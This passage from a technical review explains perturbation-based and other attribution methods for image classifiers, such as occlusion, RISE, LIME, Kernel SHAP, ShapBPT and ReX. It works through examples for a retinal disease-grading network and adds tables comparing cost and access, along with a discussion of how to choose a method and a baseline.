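In the table, F stands for a forward pass and B for a backward pass. The number of passes is a better guide to how much computation a method needs than small differences in measured time. Nishankar and colleagues recorded 32 milliseconds per image for the plain gradient, 27 for Grad-CAM and 480 for integrated gradients, but only 21 for SmoothGrad, which repeats the plain gradient calculation many times. Fixed overheads and batching probably explain the low SmoothGrad figure. Years refer to first release or publication, and sources differ by a year or more for some methods. "Signed" means the map can show evidence against the class as well as for it.

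| Method | Year | Access needed | Passes | Output resolution | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2013 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B | Pixel | Only if the sign is kept; shows sensitivity |
| Gradient × Input | 2016 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B | Pixel | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B per noisy copy | Pixel | Only if the sign is kept; shows sensitivity |
| VarGrad | 2018 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B per noisy copy | Pixel | No |
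| Integrated gradients | 2017 | Input gradient | 20–300 F and B | Pixel | Yes |
| Expected Gradients | 2020 | Input gradient, sample images | 1 F, 1 B per sample | Pixel | Yes |
| Blur IG | 2020 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B per blur step | Pixel | Yes |
| Guided IG | 2021 | Input gradient | 1 F, 1 B per step, in sequence | Pixel | Yes |
| XRAI | 2019 | Input gradient | Two runs of integrated gradients | Region | Usually shown as a ranking |
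| FullGrad | 2019 | Gradients and biases of all layers | 1 F, 1 B | Pixel, blended with coarser layers | No |
| DeconvNet | 2014 | All layers | 1 F, 1 altered B | Pixel | Not reliably; negative signals removed |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2014 | All layers | 1 F, 1 altered B | Pixel | Not reliably; negative signals removed |
| LRP | 2015 | All layers, a rule for each | 1 F, 1 altered B | Pixel | Depends on the rule |
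| Deep Taylor Decomposition | 2017 | All layers, a rule for each | 1 F, 1 altered B | Pixel | No |
| DeepLIFT | 2017 | All layers | 2 F, 1 altered B | Pixel | Yes |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2017 | All layers, sample images | DeepLIFT once per baseline | Pixel | Yes |
| CAM | 2016 | Last feature maps and class weights | 1 F | Layer grid, e.g. 7 × 7 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | One layer and its gradient | 1 F, partial B | Layer grid, e.g. 7 × 7 | No |
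| Grad-CAM++ | 2018 | One layer and its gradient | 1 F, partial B | Layer grid, e.g. 7 × 7 | No |
| LayerCAM | 2021 | One layer and its gradient | 1 F, partial B | Layer grid, finer in early layers | No |
| Raw attention | 2020 | Last attention matrix | 1 F | Patch grid, e.g. 14 × 14 | No |
| Attention rollout | 2020 | All attention matrices | 1 F | Patch grid, e.g. 14 × 14 | No |
| LRP-based attention (Chefer) | 2021 | All layers and attention gradients | 1 F, 1 B, 1 altered B | Patch grid, e.g. 14 × 14 | No |

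## Methods that alter the image and watch the score

These methods change the photograph, run the network again and record how the class score changes. If covering a hemorrhage with a grey square lowers the "diseased" score from 0.9 to 0.4, the hemorrhage's attribution is 0.5 for that particular change. Most of these methods need only the score, so they work on any network design, including models that a vendor makes available only through a web page. The methods require hundreds or thousands of runs per photograph, and their results depend on what replaces the covered pixels.

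To compare these methods, suppose a photograph contains two hemorrhages, A and B. The "diseased" score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.4 with only B, and 0.1 with neither.

### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method, and it comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Zeiler and Fergus. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The attribution of patch j is the drop in the score:

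O_j = F(x) − F(x with patch j covered)

In one photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active late feature map responded to text on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show which parts of an image affect its prediction.

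In the example, occlusion gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.1. These add up to 0.6, but covering both hemorrhages lowers the score by 0.8, because when only one is covered, the other partly makes up for it. A value is negative when covering the region raises the score. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a region may belong to a competing class.

A 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 16)/8 + 1 = 27 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, so the map takes 27 × 27 = 729 evaluations, plus one for the unaltered photograph. On a 512-pixel retinal photograph, the same patch and step would take 63 × 63 = 3,969 evaluations for the map.

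Patch size matters as much as step size. A patch smaller than the lesion may leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise, while a large patch covers several structures at once. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 because the maps looked like a good compromise between sharp and smooth, which doesn't establish the right size for retinal images.

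### Hiding many regions at random

RISE hides many parts of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, fill a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the image by it. After N such masks M_n, the value of pixel i is

R_i = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_n F(x ⊙ M_n) · M_n(i)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts this more simply: ignoring the smoothing, the value is the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used a coarse grid because masking pixels independently would require far more samples and could provoke erratic responses to tiny changes.

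If all four combinations in the example are equally likely, A gets (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and B gets 0.65. A pixel with no influence gets 0.55, the average of all four scores, not zero. A RISE map needs that average as its reference point because a colour scale that starts at zero will make irrelevant tissue look important.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found background noise in some maps. Halving the random error takes four times as many masks. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of sheep partly as "cow", and RISE traced that label to the single black sheep.

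Sobol attribution (2021) also uses random masks but asks how much of the variation in the score each region causes. Its total index for region i is

S_i = E[Var(F | all other regions fixed)] / Var(F)

Showing and hiding A moves the score between 0.9 and 0.4 when B is visible, a variance of 0.0625, and between 0.8 and 0.1 when B is hidden, a variance of 0.1225. Dividing the average of these variances, 0.0925, by the overall variance of 0.1025 gives A an index of 0.90. The same calculation gives B an index of 0.12. The indices sum to slightly more than 1 because each includes the interaction between A and B. With N base samples and d regions, the usual estimate takes N(d + 2) evaluations, or 2,112 for an 8 by 8 grid and N = 32.

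HSIC attribution (2022) takes its name from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of statistical dependence. It compares every pair of masked images twice, once by whether they treat region i alike and once by how close their scores are. If pairs that match on the region also tend to have similar scores, the score depends on that region. For n masks, the estimate is

HSIC_i = trace(K_i H L H) / (n − 1)²

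where K_i holds the first set of similarities, L holds the second, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC usually needs fewer samples than Sobol, but the basic version can miss interactions. If the score rose only when exactly one of two regions was visible, each region alone would look irrelevant to HSIC, while the total Sobol index would be 1 for both. Neither method shows whether a region raised or lowered the score.

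### Fitting a simple model to segments

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, first divides the photograph into segments of similar pixels, called superpixels. It greys out random sets of segments, records the scores and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, gives the quantity to minimise:

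Σ_z π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered image, g is the linear model, π(z) gives more weight to images that resemble the original, and Ω(g) limits the number of segments in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

If the four combinations in the example have equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. As the weight on the image with neither hemorrhage shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0.1, the occlusion values. LIME's results therefore depend on the weighting, and two teams with different settings can get different maps from the same network.

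Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model fits badly where the network's response is strongly non-linear, although the size of the error shows when this happens. They also note that segments can't express evidence that covers the whole image, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to label photographs "retro". A retinal network that responds to overall colour or exposure would pose the same problem.

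Kernel SHAP (2017) keeps LIME's procedure but chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. For a segment, this is the average change in the score when it appears, over every order of revealing the segments:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of segments that exclude i, n is the number of segments, and v(S) is the score when only S is visible. In the example, A adds 0.7 if it appears first and 0.5 if it appears second, so its value is 0.6. B adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference in score between the original image and the completely covered one. This is the completeness property of integrated gradients, with the covered image as the baseline.

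An exact calculation for 50 segments would need 2⁵⁰ evaluations, about a million billion. Kernel SHAP instead samples sets of segments and gives each set the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is largest for sets that hide or show almost everything, because these isolate the effect of single segments best. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty set, so the software makes the linear model match those two scores exactly.

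### ShapBPT: Shapley values on a tree of regions

LIME can't correct a bad segmentation once it has started. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed segments with a hierarchy and refines it where the evidence lies. The procedure has three steps.

1. Build the tree. Every pixel starts as its own region. The software repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of (colour range)² × area × √perimeter, all measured on the merged region, until one region covers the whole image. The record of these merges is a binary partition tree, the "BPT" in the name.
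2. Divide the credit from the top down. The whole image starts with the difference between the original and the grey image's scores. When a region T splits into T₁ and T₂, the value of a pixel i in T₁ is

   Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁)

   where Q is the set of regions already visible. In words, the method measures T₁ once with its sibling visible and once with it hidden, and averages the two.
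3. Spend the budget where it counts. The method keeps splitting the region with the largest value until it has used up its allowance of evaluations, then spreads each remaining region's value evenly over its pixels.

The results are Owen values, an approximation to Shapley values that treats distant regions as blocks. While the method examines the left half of a retina, the right half is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. Splitting the whole tree evenly to four levels yields 16 regions and takes 170 evaluations, whereas exact Shapley values for 16 regions would take 65,536. The number of evaluations still roughly quadruples with each further level, so the tree needs to reach the relevant region in few splits.

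Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments on convolutional networks, transformers, an object detector and a system that finds defects. With only 100 evaluations, ShapBPT did better than most of the competing methods. Twenty students ranked its maps first more often than those of three other methods. One experiment replaced the network with a formula whose score is the visible share of an object, so the correct answer is known. At every number of evaluations they compared, ShapBPT beat a SHAP variant that splits the image into rectangles. But this formula suits ShapBPT well because the evidence exactly fills the object's outline.

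Real networks may use a texture or a corner of the background, and the crisp edges in a ShapBPT map, like those in an XRAI map, come from the photograph's colours. When Rashid and colleagues removed the colour term from the merging rule, the best overlap with the marked objects fell by 24%. Small lesions may be harder for ShapBPT because the rule favours merging small areas. A microaneurysm a few pixels wide could join the surrounding tissue early and end up deep in the tree, where a run with few model evaluations never reaches it.

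### Searching for the best mask

Another group of methods searches for one good mask instead of averaging over many. Meaningful perturbation (2017) starts with a mask m between 0 (replace the pixel) and 1 (keep it) and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

F(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̃) + λ Σ_i (1 − m_i) + a penalty for jagged masks

where x̃ is the replacement, often a blurred copy of the photograph. The first term rewards a low class score, and the second charges for every pixel removed. The penalty discourages scattered masks that fool the network without removing anything recognisable. The search uses gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only scores.

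The trade-off λ is awkward to set because changing it changes the size of the region. Extremal perturbation (2019) fixes the area instead. It looks for the smooth mask that keeps, say, 5% of the image and gives the highest class score, then repeats the search for other sizes. In the example, if the mask could fit only one hemorrhage, the best mask would keep A, and the map would omit B even though B contributes.

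I-GOS (2019), short for integrated-gradients optimized saliency, also searches for a mask that lowers the score, but it chooses the direction of each step differently. Following ordinary gradients can leave the search stuck in a poor local optimum. Like integrated gradients, I-GOS averages the gradients along a path, in this case from the current masked image to the fully replaced one, which gives a better search direction. It needs fewer steps, but each step requires several gradient computations.

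### The causal method: which pixels are enough?

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also look for a small region, but their tool, ReX, needs only the network's label, not gradients or scores. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the original label when a fixed value replaces all the others. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

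If the network in the example classifies an image as "diseased" when the score is above 0.5, hemorrhage A is enough by itself to produce that label. If each hemorrhage is treated as one unit, A has a responsibility of 1 and B has a responsibility of 0. If either hemorrhage were enough alone, both would have a responsibility of 1, but occlusion would give both 0 if the score stayed at its maximum when only one was covered.

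Finding exact explanations is intractable, so ReX approximates them:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests the 14 combinations that hide some but not all of them.
2. It assigns responsibility to the rectangles in the combinations that keep the label. One that is enough alone gets 1, and two that are needed together get ½ each.
3. It splits the promising rectangles into four again. If two are needed together, it keeps one intact while it splits the other.
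4. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a map.
6. It adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the label returns. Those pixels are the explanation.

The pseudocode for step 2 counts hidden rectangles and doesn't reproduce the values in the paper's definition and example, so anyone who reimplements the method should compare their version with the released code. By default, the method refines only the smallest successful combination. If a single rectangle were enough each time, a 224-pixel image would need about seven rounds of splitting, or roughly 2,000 evaluations across all 20 starts.

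On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, ReX needed an average of 3.3% of the image's pixels to restore the label, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 10.3% for RISE. On a transformer, ReX needed 17%. This comparison favours ReX, which is built to find small sufficient sets of pixels. The ranking of the older methods also varies between papers, as LIME beat RISE on ResNet-50 in these tests, but Petsiuk and colleagues found the reverse in 2018. In both cases, the paper's own method came first on most measures.

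Kernel SHAP did worst, at 67%, and Chockler and colleagues suggest that it may not suit images. But they ran every tool at its default settings, and using too few samples for the number of features would produce the same result. ShapBPT also uses Shapley values and performed well, which suggests that Shapley values themselves are not the problem.

The definition treats a fall in the score from 0.99 to 0.51 as no change, because the label stays the same. If the retinal team's network labels a blank image "healthy", the explanation for every healthy eye is the empty set. ReX is more informative for a positive finding, especially one with several separate causes. For one photograph of a starfish, its map yielded four different regions, each enough on its own to produce the label.

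### Testing the network's own maps

Score-CAM (2019) and Ablation-CAM (2020) build the same kind of map as Grad-CAM but replace the gradient weights with measured effects. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask. A feature map that keeps the class score high when it masks the photograph gets a large weight. Ablation-CAM leaves the photograph alone and sets one feature map at a time to zero inside the network. The weight is the relative fall in the class score:

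w_k = (y_c − y_c without map k) / y_c

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is 0.33. Both methods then combine the weighted maps as Grad-CAM does.

Neither method needs gradients, but both need access to a late layer. They test every feature map separately, which means 2,048 tests for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM needs less computation per test because only the layers after the change have to run again. Both keep Grad-CAM's coarse 7 by 7 grid, so the extra computation gives better-founded weights but no finer detail.

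### How segment shape and fill colour enter the result

Every method in this family replaces a region of the image and measures the effect, which requires choosing both the region and the replacement. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, isolated the first choice by using LIME to explain one ResNet-50 on scanned forms, invoices and budgets, changing only the segmentation. The rank correlation of the segments' importance between repeated runs on the same page was 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, both common superpixel algorithms, and 0.93 with boxes around the printed text. The text boxes also showed that the network was relying on identification codes printed on the pages, a shortcut that superpixels often obscured.

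Meaningful segments only partly explain the consistency. A plain 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most consistent at 0.98, and consistency fell steadily as Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer grids. Fewer segments leave fewer coefficients to estimate from the same samples. A retinal team could therefore get a very stable map from a grid too coarse to separate a lesion from the optic disc. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which LIME performed poorly because its segments had no medical meaning.

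The fill can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to the network. On a retina, a black patch could resemble a large hemorrhage, so covering healthy tissue might raise the "diseased" score. Blurring avoids hard edges, but networks can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. A light blur could also erase a microaneurysm but leave a large hemorrhage recognisable. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that uses random pixel values, which are less likely to form a new feature.

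A more fundamental problem is that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. The network was trained on whole retinas, so its training did not determine how it should score a retina with half its area missing. A fall in the score may reflect the loss of evidence, the unfamiliarity of the image, or both. The risk differs between methods. A 16×16-pixel patch covers 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image, RISE hides about half the image on average, and ReX tests a few fragments on an otherwise blank image.

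Chockler and colleagues defend partly covered images as valid inputs because objects in real scenes often block one another. This argument is reasonable for a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, but much weaker for images that are 97% blank and for retinal images, since a camera never records a retina behind a grey square.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) offers a more realistic replacement. Its LIME-G variant keeps LIME's default 50 segments and 1,000 samples but fills the removed segments with plausible content from a generative model instead of grey. The result also depends on the generative model, which might paint a new lesion where the old one was or fail to produce convincing retinal tissue. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis with two or three fills. Regions that stay important under all of them are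 better supported than those that are important under only one. The score of the fully covered image shows whether the fill itself pushes the classifier towards a class.

### Cost and access compared

The two tables list 36 methods, these 13 and the 23 gradient-based and internal-signal methods. The total depends on whether variants count. Treating VarGrad as a form of SmoothGrad would lower it, while adding HiResCAM, AttnLRP or LIME-G would raise it. The figure of 56 in Sarpong and Commey's survey is the number of papers rather than methods.

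In the table, an evaluation is one run of the network on an altered image, and F and B again stand for forward and backward passes. Most of the numbers are typical settings, which the user can change.

| Method | Year | Access needed | Evaluations | Output resolution | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2013 | Class score | 729 (16-pixel patch, 8-pixel step) | Grid of patch positions, e.g. 27 × 27 | Yes |
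| LIME | 2016 | Class score | 1,000 | Segment | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | 2017 | Class score | Set by the user; 2ⁿ for exact values | Segment | Yes |
| Meaningful perturbation | 2017 | Input gradient | Hundreds of F and B | Coarse mask, enlarged | No |
| RISE | 2018 | Class score | 4,000–8,000 | Pixel, smoothed from 7 × 7 masks | No |
| Extremal perturbation | 2019 | Input gradient | Hundreds of F and B per area | Smooth mask | No |
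| I-GOS | 2019 | Input gradient | Hundreds of F and B, in fewer steps | Mask grid set by the user | No |
| Score-CAM | 2019 | One layer's feature maps, class score | One per feature map, e.g. 2,048 | Layer grid, e.g. 7 × 7 | No |
| Ablation-CAM | 2020 | Control of one layer's feature maps | One partial F per feature map | Layer grid, e.g. 7 × 7 | No |
| Sobol | 2021 | Class score | N(d + 2), e.g. 2,112 | Mask grid, e.g. 8 × 8 | No |
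| HSIC | 2022 | Class score | Hundreds to about 1,500 | Mask grid, e.g. 8 × 8 | No |
| ReX (causal method) | 2024; journal version 2026 | Label only | Roughly 2,000 for 20 starts | Pixel, averaged from small rectangles | No |
| ShapBPT | 2026 | Class score | 100–1,000 | Region, finer where the value is high | Yes |

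## Matching a method to the question

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same photograph without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A model with only two inputs can show this.

### One model, three different answers

Suppose a network receives two numbers, the amounts of two kinds of lesion in a photograph, and computes the disease score

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

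The score rises with the total amount of lesion, up to a maximum of 1. The photograph has values (2, 1) and a score of 1. The baseline, an eye without lesions, has values (0, 0) and a score of 0.

- Gradient: the total of 3 is far above the point where the score stops rising, so a slight change to either input has no effect. The attribution is (0, 0).
- Occlusion: setting x₁ to 0 leaves a total of 1, and setting x₂ to 0 leaves a total of 2. The score stays at 1 both times, so the attribution is again (0, 0).
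- Integrated gradients: the straight line from the baseline to the photograph passes through the points (2α, α), where the total is 3α. The gradient is 1 for both inputs until α reaches 1/3 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying by the inputs gives (2/3, 1/3).
- Shapley values: whichever lesion type appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

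The gradient suits someone asking whether slightly more or less of a lesion would change the score. A doctor who learns that one of the marks was dust on the lens should use occlusion to check whether the score would be the same without it. Here it would, so zero is the correct answer. The two methods agree in this case only because the total is so large. For the values (0.7, 0.6), the gradient still gives (0, 0), but occlusion gives (0.4, 0.3).

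Integrated gradients suits someone who wants to divide the increase over a healthy eye's score according to how much of each lesion type is present. Shapley values suit someone who wants each type to count only as present or absent. Either type alone would have produced the full score, so their Shapley values are equal, even though there is twice as much of the first.

The output of a real network usually flattens gradually. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

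Formal requirements only partly settle which answer to prefer. Under the sensitivity requirement used in *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this requirement. Occlusion satisfies it but still returns (0, 0) in the example above, because the requirement doesn't cover two features that can substitute for each other. This gap matters for images of diseased retinas, which often have many lesions.

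Intuition doesn't settle the choice of method either. *IG2* (2024) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), where integrated gradients assigns zero to x₂. The paper calls this inconsistent with intuition and uses it to argue for a different path and baseline. Shapley values fit that intuition, assigning 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. But occlusion also assigns zero to x₂, because x₁ alone keeps the output at 3. The intuition is sound only if the question is what x₂ could have contributed without x₁.

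### Eight methods as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn this observation into a general account. They treat an explanation as a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the classifier f on altered versions of one input x₀:

g* = argmin_g E_ξ[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random alteration, and the loss ℓ measures how poorly g approximates f on the altered input. The weights of the best-fitting g are the attribution. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which g has to approximate f. Han and colleagues prove that eight methods fit this description and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. One of the eight, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that adds noise to the inputs instead of removing them.

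| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Score |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled down very slightly | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Change in score |
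| LIME | Random sets of features removed, with more weight near the original | Score |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Score |

The proof for SmoothGrad uses the fact that a linear model has the same gradient w everywhere. The best w therefore has the smallest average squared distance to the classifier's gradients at the noisy copies. That w is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad formula. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the alteration scales the whole input, so the chain rule multiplies each gradient by x₀. The best w is then the input times the average gradient, or (2/3, 1/3) in the example above.

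This account explains why methods disagree and leads to what Han and colleagues call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class G could achieve over all inputs. In the two-input example, "zero weight for both inputs, score always 1" is a perfect description near (2, 1), but it is wrong by 1 when the neighbourhood is extended to (0, 0).

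The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. To prove it, Han and colleagues take the input where the explanation is worst and choose a neighbourhood that stretches from x₀ to that input. For a photograph, that input could be a noise pattern that no camera would record. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best everywhere, but one method could still be best for all realistic photographs of retinas.

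### What the selection rule settles

Han and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. If the classifier is linear, the method should return the classifier's weights. For continuous inputs, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. Integrated gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. For binary inputs, which are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion.

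Pixel values are continuous, so under the rule the retinal team would choose the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. In the two-input example the gradient gives (0, 0), and so does SmoothGrad unless the noise is large. Han and colleagues also accept a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication, but that gives (1/3, 1/3), which doesn't show that there was twice as much of one lesion as of the other. These are poor answers for a doctor who wants to know what produced the grade. The rule tests whether a method reports weights or contributions, and both are correct descriptions of a linear model. Han and colleagues trace the failures on continuous inputs to how the loss is written and show that a small change would fix them for linear models.

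The rule also depends on how the team represents its photograph. If the team divides the image into regions that are either visible or covered, the input becomes binary. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion then satisfy the rule, and the other five methods no longer apply. Han and colleagues let the user choose the neighbourhood within each type of input. Their account doesn't cover Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT.

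Based on this work, the team can choose a method by deciding which altered photographs the explanation should be accurate on. If the concern is camera noise, it should be accurate on noisy copies, which favours SmoothGrad. To find out whether a lesion affects the classifier's output, the team needs accuracy on copies with the lesion removed, which favours occlusion or a Shapley method.

A test that alters inputs favours attribution methods built around the same kind of alteration. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on two tables of data, one on life expectancy with 20 features and one on home loans with 24. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and checked how little the predictions changed. When they replaced those features with zeros, the five methods that scale or remove inputs did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did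 best. Han and colleagues ran no experiments on images, but nothing in the argument is specific to tables.

### Ten attributes on a saliency card

Boggust and colleagues start from what users need. Each of their saliency cards summarizes one method in a standard format, covering ten attributes in three groups. They based the cards on a review of 25 method papers and 33 evaluations.

| Group | Attribute | What the card records |
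|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same map |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much the result depends on settings the user must choose |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | How much access to the model the method needs |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How long one map takes |
| Methodology | Semantic directness | How easily someone can grasp what the numbers mean |
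| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects which changes to the input affect the output |
| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the target class |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes meaningfully |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Whether the map leaves out unnecessary features |
| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Whether what a viewer sees matches the numbers |

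The cards do not produce an overall score, and the interviews suggest why one would be unhelpful. A computational biologist needed minimal maps because colleagues would otherwise have to examine hundreds of amino acids. A developer of attribution methods wanted the opposite, because a minimal map might leave out a spurious clue. In MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*, Boggust says that no two participants had the same priorities, even in the same role. (The article counts eight participants, but the paper lists nine.)

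The participant closest to the retinal team's doctors was a radiologist who had never used an attribution method. The radiologist considered determinism essential, out of concern that a map that shifted slightly between runs could affect a diagnosis. Low dependence on settings and a picture that matches the numbers were also essential. Minimality was unimportant, because radiologists are used to noisy images. This suggests that developers may be wrong to assume doctors want a clean map, but ophthalmologists may have different priorities from this one radiologist.

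Participants using the cards picked a method in a few minutes and could give reasons for their choice. Boggust and colleagues did not test whether these choices led to more accurate conclusions about a model, so the cards are better supported as a checklist than as a way to choose well.

### The baseline is part of the question

Under hyperparameter dependence, the cards include the warning that integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to black pixels, even those that show a fracture on an X-ray.

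For dark pixels that are not completely black, the effect can be worse. Suppose a pixel's disease score falls steadily by 0.5 as its brightness goes from 0 (black) to 1 (white), because darkness suggests bleeding. A hemorrhage pixel has a brightness of 0.2, and the healthy tissue around it has 0.6. Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's difference from the baseline by the gradient of −0.5:

- Black baseline: (0.2 − 0) × (−0.5) = −0.1
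- White baseline: (0.2 − 1) × (−0.5) = +0.4
- Healthy-tissue baseline: (0.2 − 0.6) × (−0.5) = +0.2

With a black baseline, the hemorrhage appears as evidence against disease because its pixels are brighter than black and brightness lowers the score. The calculation is correct, but doctors don't need to know how an eye differs from a black image. A white baseline corrects the sign for the hemorrhage but makes bright lesions, such as the fatty deposits that also occur in diabetic retinopathy, appear as evidence against disease instead.

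Two baselines come closer to answering the doctor's question. A heavily blurred copy of the same photograph replaces small lesions with roughly the colour of the tissue around them. Expected Gradients, with photographs of healthy eyes as the baseline, shows what sets this eye apart from them. But vessels run differently in every eye, so some of the attribution may reflect anatomy instead of disease. In both cases the team should run the network on the baseline. If a blurred copy of a severely diseased eye still scores as severe, the method has almost no difference in score to explain.

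### Why this grade and not another

The choice of target also changes the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but do little to distinguish a dog from a cat, so a map is easy to misread if the question isn't stated with it.

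Most methods can answer all of these questions, because they explain whatever number the user gives them. Elisha and colleagues adapt them by changing that number:

| Question | Number to explain | Retinal example |
|---|---|---|
| Why A? | f_A | Why grade 3? |
| Why A and not B? | f_A − f_B | Why grade 3 and not grade 2? |
| Why A and not the rest of its group? | f_A − Σ f_c over the others | Why grade 3 and not another diseased grade? |
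| Why this group? | Σ f_c over the group | Why diseased at all? |
| Why this group and not that one? | Difference between the two sums | Why grades 2–4 and not 0–1? |

Comparing classes A and B with Grad-CAM means computing the gradients of f_A − f_B, the difference between their scores, and leaving out the final ReLU so that evidence for B stays visible as negative values. For integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, subtracting the finished map for B from the map for A gives the same result as applying the method to f_A − f_B, provided both maps use the same baseline and settings and keep their signs. This doesn't work for finished Grad-CAM maps, because the ReLU has already removed the negative values from each.

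The formula for one class against its group can mislead if the scores are logits, as they are in the paper's Grad-CAM example. Suppose a lesion raises the logits of all four diseased grades by 1. The lesion doesn't favour grade 3 over the other three, but the formula gives 1 − 3 = −2, which counts it as strong evidence against grade 3. Subtracting the average of the other three logits instead gives the correct value, zero. With probabilities, contrasting one grade with all the others adds nothing, because p₃ − (1 − p₃) = 2p₃ − 1, which produces the same map as p₃ at twice the strength.

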